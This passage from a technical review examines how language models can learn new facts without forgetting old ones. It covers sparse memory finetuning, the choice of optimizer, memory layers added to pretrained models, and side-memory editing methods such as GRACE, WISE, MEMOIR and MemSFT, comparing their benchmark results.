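For example, suppose that there are 1,000 background batches and the current batch makes 10,000 reads. It reads one slot 300 times, but 950 of the background batches also read that slot. It reads a second slot 60 times, and only 4 background batches do. The scores are

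$$0.03\times\ln\frac{1001}{951}\approx 0.0015 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.006\times\ln\frac{1001}{5}\approx 0.032$$

The second slot scores about 20 times as high, although the batch reads it only a fifth as often. A slot that the batch reads only three times would still outrank the first one if no background batch read it. A slot always scores zero if every background batch reads it.

The whole method has four steps:

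1. Count the background reads. Before finetuning, the program runs 1,000 random batches of DCLM, a public pretraining corpus, through the model and records $n(i)$ for every slot. These counts don't change during finetuning, so developers can store them with the model.
2. Count the new reads. The program runs the current training batch through the model and records $c(i)$.
3. Rank the slots. It computes the scores and selects the top $t$.
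4. Train. It takes a gradient step that changes only the values of those $t$ slots.

The program blocks the other gradients with a mask. Let $V$ be the table of values, and let $m$ be 1 for the selected slots and 0 for the rest. Before the lookup, the program replaces $V$ with

$$\tilde V = m\odot V + \mathrm{sg}(V - m\odot V)$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) tells the training software to treat what is inside as a constant. If a slot contains 5, the formula gives 5 + 0 when the slot is selected and 0 + 5 when it isn't. The model's output is the same in both cases, and unselected slots still contribute to it, but the gradient can pass only through the first term.

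With $t$ at 500, each step changes about half a million parameters, or 0.02% of the model. The method doesn't need labels marking where one task ends and the next begins, because it ranks the slots again for every batch. It needs some old text, but only to compute the background counts, which are stored as one number per slot.

The score protects slots that many kinds of text use, but not slots that store rare facts from pretraining. Such a slot appears in few background batches, so TF-IDF barely penalises changing it, much as CrispEdit barely penalises changes along a direction that matters to only one passage in 10,000. The slot is most at risk when the new fact is about a related subject, because the finetuning batch is then more likely to read it often. The formula also ignores how often each background batch reads a slot. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA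 and Full Finetuning* (2026) tests a rule based on KL divergence that takes this frequency into account.

### Learning 1,000 trivia facts

The first experiment imitates a deployed model that has to learn isolated facts as they arrive. Lin and colleagues turned 1,000 TriviaQA questions into statements, such as how long a swimmer was banned for tampering with a drugs test. The model saw one fact per training step, in a batch of 64 sequences that each contained one paraphrase of the statement. Putting several paraphrases in one sequence would have made the later ones trivial to predict from the earlier ones. The program ignored memory reads at padding positions, which fill out short sequences.

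They compared sparse memory finetuning, with $t$ at 500, against full finetuning and LoRA on a model without a memory layer. The main held-out benchmark was NaturalQuestions, scored by F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. F1 fell by 89% with full finetuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning. All three methods scored above 0.7 out of 1 on the new facts.

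The percentage losses are relative to low starting scores. The model without a memory layer started at only about 0.14 on NaturalQuestions, and full finetuning lowered its score by about 0.12 and LoRA by about 0.10. The memory model finished below 0.15, so it must have started below 0.17 and lost less than 0.02. The difference between the methods is still large, but the 89% loss means that a model which could answer few questions ended up answering almost none. On the 1,000 questions about the new facts, the model already scored 0.36 before any training.

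The paper's text gives HellaSwag, which tests common-sense sentence completion, as the second held-out benchmark, but the figure and the appendix show GSM8K. The GSM8K results are the model's loss on the correct answers, not the share of problems it solved. Berges and colleagues also used losses in some comparisons, because small models' accuracy can be very low and noisy. The GSM8K loss was about 1.5 before training and stayed below that with sparse memory finetuning.

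A single comparison can mislead if one method runs at a gentler setting, so Lin and colleagues varied the learning rate for every method, the rank for LoRA, and the number of trainable slots for sparse memory finetuning, from 25 to 1,000. Across these settings, sparse memory finetuning gave the best combinations of TriviaQA and HellaSwag scores. Full finetuning at learning rates above 0.000005 made the model worse on both tests than it was before training.

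The paraphrases probably helped every method. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen3 model 20 invented facts one after another, using LoRA and merging each update into the weights. When they trained on a single repeated statement of each fact, the model by the end answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% when they used 24 varied examples per fact.

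In a further test, the model learned one fact and then ten others. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised retention of the first by 38 percentage points, while using them for the first fact made no clear difference. Repetitive training on new facts evidently causes much of the forgetting of old ones. This can't explain the gap between the three methods in the trivia experiment, since all of them used paraphrases. But training a memory layer on a single bare sentence would probably give worse results.

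O'Neill and colleagues also found that a model can often state a fact without being able to use it. After repeated statements, a lenient score that accepted any answer containing the fact was 26 to 28 points higher than a strict score that required the right conclusion. Varied examples cut the gap to 3 or 4 points. The TriviaQA questions test only recall, so they don't show whether a model can reason with a fact stored in a memory slot.

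### Learning from documents

The second experiment used longer and more varied text. Lin and colleagues chose 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and collected the Wikipedia articles that contain the answers. They split the articles into 1,824 chunks of about a paragraph each. Each training step again used one chunk, and each sequence in the batch was a different synthetic reworking of it. They raised $t$ to 10,000 because a paragraph contains more information than a trivia fact.

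Full finetuning and LoRA did much better here than on single facts, and the best version of each matched sparse memory finetuning on the SimpleQA questions. Models trained with them still forgot more on the held-out benchmarks. This suggests that part of the damage in the trivia experiment came from its extremely narrow batches. Sparse memory finetuning has a smaller advantage, at least in learning, when the training text is more varied.

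Updates that are sparse at each step may not be sparse over a whole run. In the trivia experiment, 1,000 steps with 500 slots each could change almost half the table if no slot came up twice. In the document experiment, 1,824 steps with 10,000 slots each make 18 million changes, an average of about 17 per slot. The method must have changed many slots repeatedly, so later chunks could overwrite what earlier ones had stored. The ranking seems to protect general ability more by consistently avoiding the slots that ordinary text relies on than by leaving most of the table unchanged.

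### Which parts of the method matter

The memory layer by itself does not protect against forgetting. When Lin and colleagues finetuned every weight in the memory model, its loss on GSM8K rose to 3.87, the worst result in that comparison. This control is important because the memory model has about a billion more parameters than the model used for full finetuning and LoRA. Marek and colleagues found that spare capacity reduces forgetting, but the extra parameters evidently weren't enough to prevent it here.

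Restricting training to the memory table helped, and ranking the slots helped further:

| What training changes | New facts | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight in the memory model | – | by far the most forgetting |
| Every slot the batch reads | good | some forgetting |
| 500 most-read slots | about as good | more forgetting than with TF-IDF |
| 500 slots with the highest TF-IDF scores | about as good | little forgetting |
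| 50 most-read slots | clearly worse than with TF-IDF | clearly worse than with TF-IDF |

The last row shows that ranking by raw counts can also make the model learn less. The 50 slots the model reads most on a batch are probably slots it reads on almost every text, so they are a poor place to store something specific. A list of 500 slots is long enough to include some that are particular to the fact. If $t$ were large enough to cover every slot the model reads on the batch, the two rankings would give the same result.

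The choice of background text also affects learning and forgetting. When Lin and colleagues replaced the DCLM batches with the TriviaQA questions themselves, the model learned slightly less and forgot significantly more, because the counts no longer reflected which slots the model uses for other kinds of text.

They also tried NaturalQuestions as the background, so that the counts came from the test they used to measure forgetting, but it worked only about as well as DCLM. They attribute this to TF-IDF picking out slots that many of the questions share. If a slot matters to only one question, it appears in few background batches and gets little protection, even though that question is in the background data. They suggest that preserving every answer might require giving more weight to any slot that is read at all on the background text. This supports the earlier concern about rare facts,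 because the background counts protect what texts have in common. Someone who wants to keep a particular list of facts can't rely on adding the list to the background corpus.

### Why the optimizer matters

The methods in the main comparison didn't all use the same optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Full finetuning and LoRA used AdamW, the usual choice for language models. Sparse memory finetuning used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which only multiplies each gradient by the learning rate.

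Lin and colleagues had started with AdamW for everything. Sparse memory finetuning already forgot less than the other methods, and switching it to SGD reduced forgetting further. They suspect three features of AdamW, and it is easy to see how each could spoil a sparse update:

- **Momentum.** AdamW moves each weight according to a running average of its past gradients. With the usual settings, only about a tenth of a slot's movement happens in the step that selects it. The rest follows over later steps, when the slot may no longer be in the selected set. The mask blocks new gradients but not the stored average.
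- **Adaptive step sizes.** AdamW divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. A slot that the batch barely used can then move about as far as one that it used heavily.
- **Weight decay.** AdamW shrinks every weight slightly at every step, including slots outside the selected set.

Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) had already described the first problem in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, calling it "stale momentum". They trained image classifiers on five tasks in a row, using a layer in which only the 10 most active of 10,000 units respond to each image. Optimizers with momentum kept changing inactive units, and many units stopped responding to any image. With plain SGD, the sparse network reached 71% accuracy over all five tasks, compared with 21% for an ordinary layer. Adding elastic weight consolidation raised the sparse network's accuracy to 86%,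 compared with 93% from training on all the tasks at once.

The obvious worry is that SGD gave sparse memory finetuning an unfair advantage. Lin and colleagues address this by also running full finetuning and LoRA with SGD on the trivia facts. The table shows a selection of the results:

| Method, all with SGD | New facts (F1) | NaturalQuestions (F1) | GSM8K (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too low to change the model | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
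| LoRA, rank 128, learning rate 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| LoRA, rank 128, learning rate 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| Full finetuning, learning rate 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Full finetuning, learning rate 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Full finetuning, learning rate 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| Sparse memory finetuning | above 0.7 | below 0.15 | below 1.5 |

With full finetuning, the model still lost nearly all of its NaturalQuestions score under SGD by the time it had learned most of the facts. LoRA forgot less here than in the main comparison, losing about a third of its score instead of 71%, but it also learned less. Neither method came close to sparse memory finetuning on both learning and retention.

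AdamW may even have been the fairer choice for the other two methods. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) finetuned GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B with several optimizers and a range of learning rates. For a given amount of learning, models forgot least when finetuned with the same optimizer used in pretraining, and models finetuned with SGD forgot much more. For every LoRA model they trained, some version of full finetuning learned more and forgot less. So the 89% and 71% figures shouldn't be read as a general ranking of full finetuning and LoRA. The advantage of sparse memory finetuning over both is better supported, since it appeared with either optimizer.

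Sparse memory finetuning worked best with learning rates of 2 and 5 for the memory table, while a rate of 2 destroyed the model under full finetuning. The small contribution of each memory slot helps explain the difference. If a head reads 32 slots with equal weights, each slot's gradient is 1/32 of the gradient at the head's output, and a change to the slot moves the output by only 1/32 as much. Lample and colleagues also trained the memory's values at a higher rate than the rest of the model, though only four times as high.

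### How many slots a fact takes up

To find where the model stored each fact, Lin and colleagues identified a "core set" of slots that the model reads on every paraphrase of the fact and also when it answers a question about that fact. Training on the paraphrases can improve the answer only through slots that the model also reads when answering. Core sets typically contained 100 to 500 slots.

They also measured the smallest number of trainable slots with which the model could learn to answer a question:

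| Fact | Slots in the core set | Trainable slots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a swimmer's ban | 477 | 25 |
| Name of the cat in the series *Rising Damp* | 169 | 25 |
| First US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

The core set is probably larger than a fact needs, because it contains every slot that the sentences share, including any that the model reads for common words. For two of the three facts, 25 slots were enough, which is fewer than the model reads for a single token.

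The test question isn't available during training, so the core set can't be computed in advance. Lin and colleagues marked where in each sentence the model read the core slots and where it read the slots selected by TF-IDF, and the two patterns largely matched. Both often clustered at the edges of names, such as the end of "Walter Hagen". This is encouraging, but it is a visual check on a few examples.

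If facts didn't share slots, a table of about a million slots would fill up after about 2,100 facts at 500 slots per fact, or about 42,000 at 25 per fact. Facts can share slots, as they share weights in an ordinary layer, but then they can interfere with one another.

### The missing comparison with replay

The most serious gap in the evidence is that Lin and colleagues didn't compare their method with replay. They objected to replay because the amount of old data keeps growing, and *continual learning problem* likens replay to rehearsing every book you have ever read each time you write code.

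Replay may need much less than that. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* that including 1% pretraining text in the finetuning data stopped the model from forgetting its pretraining data. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that a small share of replay greatly reduces the forgetting of facts. In the trivia experiment, adding one sequence of ordinary text to each batch of 64 would have increased the training data by under 2%.

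A lack of old data needn't prevent replay either, since anyone who can run 1,000 batches of DCLM through a model to count its memory reads can also replay some of that text. When Marek and colleagues finetuned a small model on mathematics, it forgot least under full finetuning with a KL penalty on replayed text, even when the model had generated that text itself. With LoRA, the model learned less and forgot more than with plain full finetuning.

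Replaying 1% might not have been enough here, because Bethune and colleagues finetuned on text from whole domains, which is a gentler test than 64 paraphrases of one sentence at every step. But until someone compares sparse memory finetuning with replay, the 11% figure shows only that it beats two methods with no protection for old data beyond LoRA's low rank. The two approaches could also be combined by replaying old text while training only selected slots.

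Another alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, which leaves the weights alone. It stores new documents outside the model, looks up the relevant ones and puts them in the prompt. Lin and colleagues accept that this is the natural way to add facts today. Their longer-term aim is a model that improves with experience at skills such as programming, where it is harder to know what to look up. That is a reasonable motive for changing weights, but both of their experiments taught facts. A skill may depend on slots that the model reads for many kinds of text, which are exactly the ones that TF-IDF avoids.

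All of these results come from one small model that had a memory layer from the start of pretraining. *Continual learning problem* suggests that larger models might do better, because small ones have to fit more unrelated information into the same parameters, but this is a guess. A more immediate obstacle is that the model has to be pretrained with a memory layer, and few developers will train a new model from scratch to make it easier to update. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) tries to avoid this by adding memory layers to pretrained models.

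## Adding a memory to a model trained without one

A developer can insert a memory layer into a pretrained model, but the layer's keys and values start as random numbers, so it returns noise at first. Before the layer can store anything new, the developer has to train it on general text until the model works properly with it.

Other methods avoid this stage by keeping new knowledge in a side memory, which the model uses only when an input resembles something stored there.

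### Replacing a layer or adding a branch beside it

A new memory layer can take the place of a feedforward layer or run beside one. If $FF(x)$ is the output of the feedforward layer and $mem(x)$ is that of the memory, the two designs compute

$$mem(x) \qquad\text{or}\qquad FF(x) + \alpha\, mem(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number. Suppose the feedforward layer returns 3 for some input and the untrained memory returns −5. Replacing the layer changes the output from 3 to −5. Adding the memory with $\alpha = 0.01$ changes it only to 2.95, so the model starts out almost as good as before.

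Kim and Jung (2020), in *Large Product Key Memory for Pretrained Language Models*, compared the two designs on BERT, with $\alpha = 1$. They inserted two memory layers of 262,144 slots each into a pretrained model and trained the whole model for another 500,000 steps. Perplexity on a collection of books fell from 6.18 to 5.22 when the memory replaced the feedforward layers and to 5.14 when it ran beside them. Training for the same number of extra steps without a memory lowered it to 5.88.

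Models that had the memory from the start did worse (5.53 and 5.45), and one of them left most of a memory layer idle. Only 2.2% of that layer's slots were ever the best match for any token, compared with 98.2% for a memory added to a pretrained model. Kim and Jung suggest that a rarely read slot gets few updates while the rest of the model keeps changing, so the slot becomes stale and the model reads it even less.

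Replacement therefore works almost as well as addition if the training is long enough. But the training took 500,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each, or 512 million sequences in total. Few people who only want to update a model would train on that scale.

### Sparse memory in a small Qwen model

A group at the University of Michigan tried to add a memory with much less training. Its main report, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, uses Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with 494 million parameters. The procedure has three steps:

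1. Insert the memory. Layers 6, 12 and 18 each get a table of 16,384 slots, from which every token makes 64 reads.
2. Train the memory on general text. With the rest of the model frozen, the new layers train twice on 50,000 responses from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. In the additive design, $\alpha$ starts at 0.01 and also changes in this step.
3. Train selected slots on the new task. The model goes three times through 60,000 questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options each. Each training step changes the values of at most 512 slots per layer.

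The researchers trained models with LoRA and full finetuning on the same medical questions. They measured forgetting by perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and by accuracy on TriviaQA. They chose which memory slots to update either by TF-IDF, which favours slots that the model reads often on the new data but on few background texts, or by a rule based on KL divergence.

| Method | MedMCQA (%) | WikiText perplexity | TriviaQA (%) |
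|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Replacement memory, KL | 35.4 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Replacement memory, TF-IDF | 35.5 | 16.5 | 20.7 |
| Additive memory, KL | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Additive memory, TF-IDF | 34.6 | 12.8 | 25.5 |
| Additive, trainable $\alpha$, KL | 37.8 | 13.1 | 22.3 |
| Additive, trainable $\alpha$, TF-IDF | 36.9 | 13.5 | 24.5 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
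| Full finetuning | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

Additive memory with the KL rule gained 2.5 points on MedMCQA and lost 0.4 on TriviaQA. LoRA gained 4.6 points and lost 6.3, while full finetuning gained 5.4 and lost 9.3. The memory's gain is small for a test of 1,000 questions, because the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Replacement memory failed on both counts, gaining about one point on MedMCQA and losing five to eight on TriviaQA. The three discarded feedforward layers held about 39 million weights, or 8% of the model, along with whatever facts pretraining had stored in them. Two passes through 50,000 conversations could hardly restore those facts. Kim and Jung used about 5,000 times as many sequences and let the rest of the model adapt too. Most of the damage therefore probably came from removing the layers rather than from the sparse updates.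 Scores for the model between the second and third steps would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give them.

In two of the runs, $\alpha$ could also change during the medical training. This helped the model learn, but changing $\alpha$ isn't a sparse update, because $\alpha$ scales the memory's output for every token. With the KL rule, the model gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and lost 3.3 on TriviaQA.

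These results may understate what sparse updates can do, because every run used AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, which suits them better.

The group's earlier report, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, adds little evidence. It covers only the replacement design and describes the setup inconsistently. It gives the new task as HellaSwag in one place and TriviaQA in another, and the number of general training examples as both 20,000 and 10,000. The results appear only as plots, which suggest that the model learned the new task faster with sparse updates than with full finetuning and lost less of its mathematical ability.

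### How the KL rule chooses slots

Unlike TF-IDF, the KL rule in the main report takes account of how often the background text reads each slot. Let $p_i$ be the share of the current batch's reads that go to slot $i$, and $q_i$ the share of all background reads that go to it. The score is

$$\text{score}(i) = p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Added up over all slots, these scores give the KL divergence between the two patterns of reading. (The program also adds small constants to avoid dividing by zero.)

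For example, suppose the current batch makes 10,000 reads, 100 of them from one slot. Every background batch also reads that slot, but only about once in 10,000 reads. The slot's TF-IDF score is zero because it appears in every background batch, but its KL score is $0.01 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.046$, which is high. A slot that accounts for 2% of the reads in both the current batch and the background scores zero under either rule.

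The KL rule can therefore train slots that the new task uses heavily but ordinary text uses little. That may be why the rule gained 2.5 points in the additive design while TF-IDF gained 0.2. Such slots are probably common in a small table, since a 300-token response makes 19,200 reads from only 16,384 slots.

The drawback is that those slots may also hold something worth keeping. The Michigan researchers suggest that the KL rule keeps selecting the slots a batch reads most, and that repeated updates disrupt any facts stored there. The scores with a trainable $\alpha$ fit this explanation, since TriviaQA accuracy was 22.3% with the KL rule and 24.5% with TF-IDF. In the plain additive design, though, the two rules retained almost the same amount.

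Results from the group's two reports are hard to combine because the earlier KL rule estimates $q_i$ from the number of background batches that read the slot. In the example above, the rule would give the same $q_i$ to a slot that every batch reads once and a slot that every batch reads 200 times.

### Less forgetting after less learning

Additive memory forgot much less than LoRA, but it also learned only about half as much, gaining 2.5 points. Any method forgets less if it stops early or takes smaller steps, so this comparison doesn't show that memory is better. A fairer comparison would measure how much LoRA forgets when it, too, has gained only 2.5 points.

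An experiment on another task suggests that the answer may be very little. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemSFT*, trained Qwen3-14B with LoRA on a set of biology tasks, then added only a fraction of the LoRA update to the original weights. The general score is the average of five tests, including mathematics and instruction following:

| Fraction of the update | Biology | General |
|---|---|---|
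| 0 | 6.6 | 83.2 |
| 0.4 | 19.1 | 83.1 |
| 0.6 | 27.4 | 82.2 |
| 0.8 | 31.2 | 78.0 |
| 1 | 32.1 | 73.6 |

With 0.4 of the update applied, the model kept about half of what it had gained in biology and lost almost nothing elsewhere. Nearly all the forgetting came with the last part of the update, which added little learning. If LoRA behaves similarly on MedMCQA, scaling down its update could let it match additive memory on both learning and retention. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate can also substantially reduce the damage from finetuning on a specialised field.

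The Qwen comparison is also uneven because the memory was trained on 50,000 general conversations that were not used in LoRA or full finetuning. With additive memory, WikiText perplexity ended slightly below its original value, perhaps because of this extra training. A fairer test would use the same general data for every method and compare the methods at equal MedMCQA accuracy.

### GRACE: stored answers with a radius

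A side memory leaves the original weights unchanged and supplies a stored edit only when the input seems relevant to it. Existing knowledge is safe as long as the memory stays inactive. Deciding when to use the memory is difficult because a strict trigger misses paraphrases of an edited question, while a loose one fires on unrelated questions.

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRACE, a method that stores each edit as an entry with three parts. The key is the internal vector that reaches a chosen layer when the model reads the edited prompt. The value is another vector, trained with 100 steps of gradient descent to make the model give the right answer. The radius sets how close a new input's vector must be to the key. If the vector falls within the radius of its nearest key, the layer outputs the stored value. Otherwise it computes its usual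 result.

When a new edit is close to an existing key, GRACE compares the two answers. If they are the same, it widens the old entry's radius to cover the new prompt. If they differ, it sets both radii to half the distance between the keys, so two keys 2 units apart each get a radius of 1.

The first tests used small models. After 1,000 edits to a 60-million-parameter question-answering model, GRACE scored 0.96 on the edited questions, and the model's NaturalQuestions score fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. Finetuning scored 0.82 on the edited questions and lowered the NaturalQuestions score to 0.56. GRACE needed only 137 entries because nearby edits with the same answer shared an entry. Entries are also easy to inspect or delete.

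However, storing a new answer doesn't update the model's other answers that should follow from it. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of changing the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, which leaves the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic unchanged.

GRACE also performs poorly on paraphrases with larger models. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used the ZsRE question set to make 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B. GRACE scored 0.93 on the edited questions but 0.08 on paraphrases. The researchers suggest that a paraphrase produces an internal vector too far from the stored key.

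This can't be the whole explanation. When a question doesn't trigger a memory entry, the model gives its original answer, and the unedited model scored 0.36 on these questions. GRACE's paraphrase score was also 0.36 after a single edit. Its later fall to 0.08 suggests that many paraphrases triggered the wrong entry once the memory had filled up.

A larger radius covers more paraphrases, but Hartvigsen and colleagues found that it also interferes more with unrelated inputs. The best radius depends on the layer, since some layers place questions with the same meaning closer together than others do.

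### WISE: an edited copy of one layer

WISE copies the second matrix of one feedforward layer and trains only the copy. For each input, it compares what the two matrices would return. With $W$ for the original, $W'$ for the copy and $k$ for the layer's input, it uses the copy only if

$$\|(W' - W)k\| > \epsilon$$

The model uses the copy when doing so would change the output by more than a threshold. In the earlier two-key example, the smallest edit shifts the output by $r$ for the new key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and by $0.6r$ for the preserved key $(1, 0)$. With a threshold of $0.9|r|$, the new key gets the edited output, and the preserved key still gets exactly 3 instead of 3.6. But the output for an unrelated fact with the key $(0.8, 0.6)$ would shift by $0.96r$, so the model would wrongly use the copy for that fact too.

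To reduce such mistakes, WISE trains on an unrelated text alongside each edit, with a penalty that keeps the shift small for the unrelated text and large for the edit. The threshold is the smallest shift among all edits so far. Removing the penalty lowered the score on unrelated questions after 1,000 edits from 1.00 to 0.72, but raised the score on the edits themselves from 0.77 to 0.84.

WISE must also keep edits from overwriting one another inside the copy. It divides the edits into groups, trains a random subset of the weights on each group in a separate copy, and then merges the copies. With two groups, training a fifth of the weights for each worked best. Two such subsets share about 4% of the matrix's weights, where edits from different groups can conflict.

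After 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B, WISE scored 0.77 on edited questions, 0.72 on paraphrases and 1.00 on unrelated questions. One version keeps several copies and uses whichever gives the largest shift. After 3,000 edits, this version averaged 0.73 across the three scores, but it would have averaged 0.82 if it had always picked the right copy. Much of the remaining error therefore came from finding the edit rather than storing it.

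### MEMOIR: a mask for every edit

*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original matrix and adds a second one of the same size, filled with zeros. Each edit trains only some of the second matrix's columns. To choose them, the program averages the layer's inputs over the prompt, subtracts the average for 100 unrelated prompts, and finds the 4,096 largest of the 14,336 components. It then applies a fixed shuffle to their positions, so that edits don't concentrate on the components that are large for most prompts. The resulting list of columns is called a mask.

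The program stores every mask. For a new prompt, it computes a mask in the same way and finds the stored one with the most columns in common. If the overlap is above a threshold, the model uses the second matrix through that stored mask; otherwise it uses the original matrix alone. Paraphrases tend to produce similar masks, so this trigger tolerates changes in wording better than GRACE's does.

The MEMOIR paper compares the methods on Llama-3-8B, with ZsRE edits made one at a time:

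| Method | Number of edits | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| MEMOIR | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | 15,000 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 15,000 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 15,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| MEMOIR | 15,000 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

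The trigger provides most of the protection for unrelated answers. When the researchers removed the matching step and let every prompt use its own mask, the score on unrelated questions fell from 1.00 to 0.68 after 1,000 edits, and the score on paraphrases fell from 0.85 to 0.77.

MEMOIR's edits still share weights. Each mask covers 29% of the columns, so the average column takes part in 286 of the first 1,000 edits and about 4,300 of the first 15,000. This overlap is hard to avoid because smaller masks gave the edits too few weights to work with. Larger masks caused the edits to overwrite one another more and made them harder to tell apart.

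AlphaEdit is a weak competitor over such long sequences. BetaEdit, which also changes the original weights, still worked after 10,000 single ZsRE edits in a different test, so a side memory isn't always necessary for making thousands of edits.

The near-perfect scores on unrelated questions also come from an easy test. In one example from the WISE paper, the edit is about which continent Berkner Island is on, and the unrelated question is who gets the golden boot in a tie. Almost any trigger could separate the two. A harder question would be which sea surrounds Berkner Island, or which continent a different island belongs to. As with CounterFact, one would expect most of the mistakes to be on neighbouring facts like these.

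All three methods also struggle when the new text is more than a rewording of the edit. In another test, the researchers edited GPT-J with short AI-written passages about recent subjects, then measured how well it predicted the real Wikipedia text about those subjects. After 75 edits, all three methods scored at least 0.96 on the passages themselves. On the Wikipedia text, GRACE scored 0.28, WISE 0.37 and MEMOIR 0.38, compared with 0.21 for the unedited model.

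### MemSFT: a second model as the memory

GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR store separate corrections. MemSFT applies the same idea to finetuning for a whole field, and its memory is a complete language model with 8 billion parameters. The original model, or backbone, stays frozen. Building the system takes three steps:

1. Make a searchable store of the training answers. For every token in an answer, the program saves the model's internal vector at that point, together with the token that came next.
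2. Train the memory model. At each position, the program looks up the 2,047 most similar stored vectors and turns their next tokens into a probability distribution. The memory model learns to match this distribution as well as the correct answer. After training, nobody needs the store any more.
3. Train a router. This small network looks at the internal vectors of both models and at how confident each is, then sets a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for every token.

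The system's prediction is a mixture of the two models' predictions:

$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{backbone} + \lambda\,p_{memory}$$

The router trains on a mixture of general and specialised examples, with a penalty that pushes $\lambda$ down on the general examples and up on the specialised ones. It therefore needs some general data, about 15,000 examples in these experiments.

The paper tests MemSFT on biology tasks, many of which involve DNA or protein sequences, and on Chinese legal tasks. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, with the average of the five general tests after each kind of training:

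| Method | Biology | General, after biology | Law | General, after law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.6 | 83.2 | 49.8 | 83.2 |
| Full finetuning | 41.2 | 51.8 | 55.0 | 73.0 |
| LoRA | 32.1 | 73.6 | 56.5 | 69.7 |
| MemSFT | 42.9 | 83.6 | 56.5 | 83.8 |

MemSFT learned at least as much as LoRA and full finetuning here, unlike the additive memory in the small Qwen model, so its better retention doesn't come from learning less. It also did better than LoRA with replay, which trained on equal numbers of biology and general examples and scored 34.5 on biology and 78.5 on the general tests. The same biology memory raised the score of a 235-billion-parameter model from 1.1 to 42.1 and left its general average unchanged.

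Putting training examples in the prompt was no substitute for the memory. With up to 50 retrieved examples, Qwen3-14B scored only 12.2 on biology.

The router protects general ability. When the researchers fixed $\lambda$ at 0.1, the model kept its general score but learned nothing about biology. At 0.7, the biology score was 29.7 and the general average fell to 44.3. They also replaced the memory with an ordinary finetuned Qwen3-8B and trained a new router. This version scored 37.3 on biology and 83.8 on the general tests, where the finetuned model alone averaged only 67.0. So the added model can forget a great deal without harming the system, provided the router gives it little weight on tasks it has forgotten.

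The router sometimes gets this wrong. On one legal task, calculating the damages in criminal cases, the original model scored 95.6, MemSFT 78.4 and full finetuning 62.8. The biology tasks are probably easier to route, because a string of DNA looks nothing like an ordinary question.

MemSFT's main disadvantage is its size. An 8-billion-parameter memory must run beside the backbone for every token, which increases the computation of a 14-billion-parameter model by more than half. The MemSFT paper reports that adapting four Qwen3 models took 22% of the computation needed to finetune each one separately, but this figure covers only training. The four models could share one memory because they use the same tokens. However, according to the model card *MemSFT Qwen3 Routers*, each combination of backbone, memory size and field needs its own router. The experiments used only one memory at a time,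 so it is unclear how well a router would choose between biology and law if a model had a memory for each.

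## Interference between updates stored in the same memory

Sparse memory finetuning steers new facts away from the slots that the model reads when processing ordinary text. It doesn't protect slots already filled by earlier updates, because Lin and colleagues never add the new facts to their background counts. A model that keeps learning could therefore retain its pretrained knowledge but overwrite facts it learned in earlier updates.

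Wu measured both kinds of loss on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model pretrained with a large memory table. Updates to the table disturbed the model's performance on general text much less than LoRA did, but they interfered with one another about as much as LoRA updates did.

### A memory addressed by short runs of tokens

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a table of 320 million rows, each holding 160 numbers. The table has 51.2 billion parameters, and the rest of the model has 125 billion. At each token, the model uses the last two tokens and the last three to choose which rows to read. These runs of consecutive tokens are called n-grams. Hash functions, which are fixed formulas, turn each n-gram into row numbers. The model has eight functions for pairs and eight for triples, so it reads 16 rows per token. It joins these rows into one vector, scales it with a gate that depends on the context, and adds the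 result to its internal vectors at the second of its 48 layers.

The design follows *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), which calls such a memory an Engram. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) explains that an Engram adds capacity for almost no extra computation per token, and that the computer can fetch its rows in advance from cheaper storage because the text alone determines the row numbers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes another model with 196 billion parameters in two of these memories.

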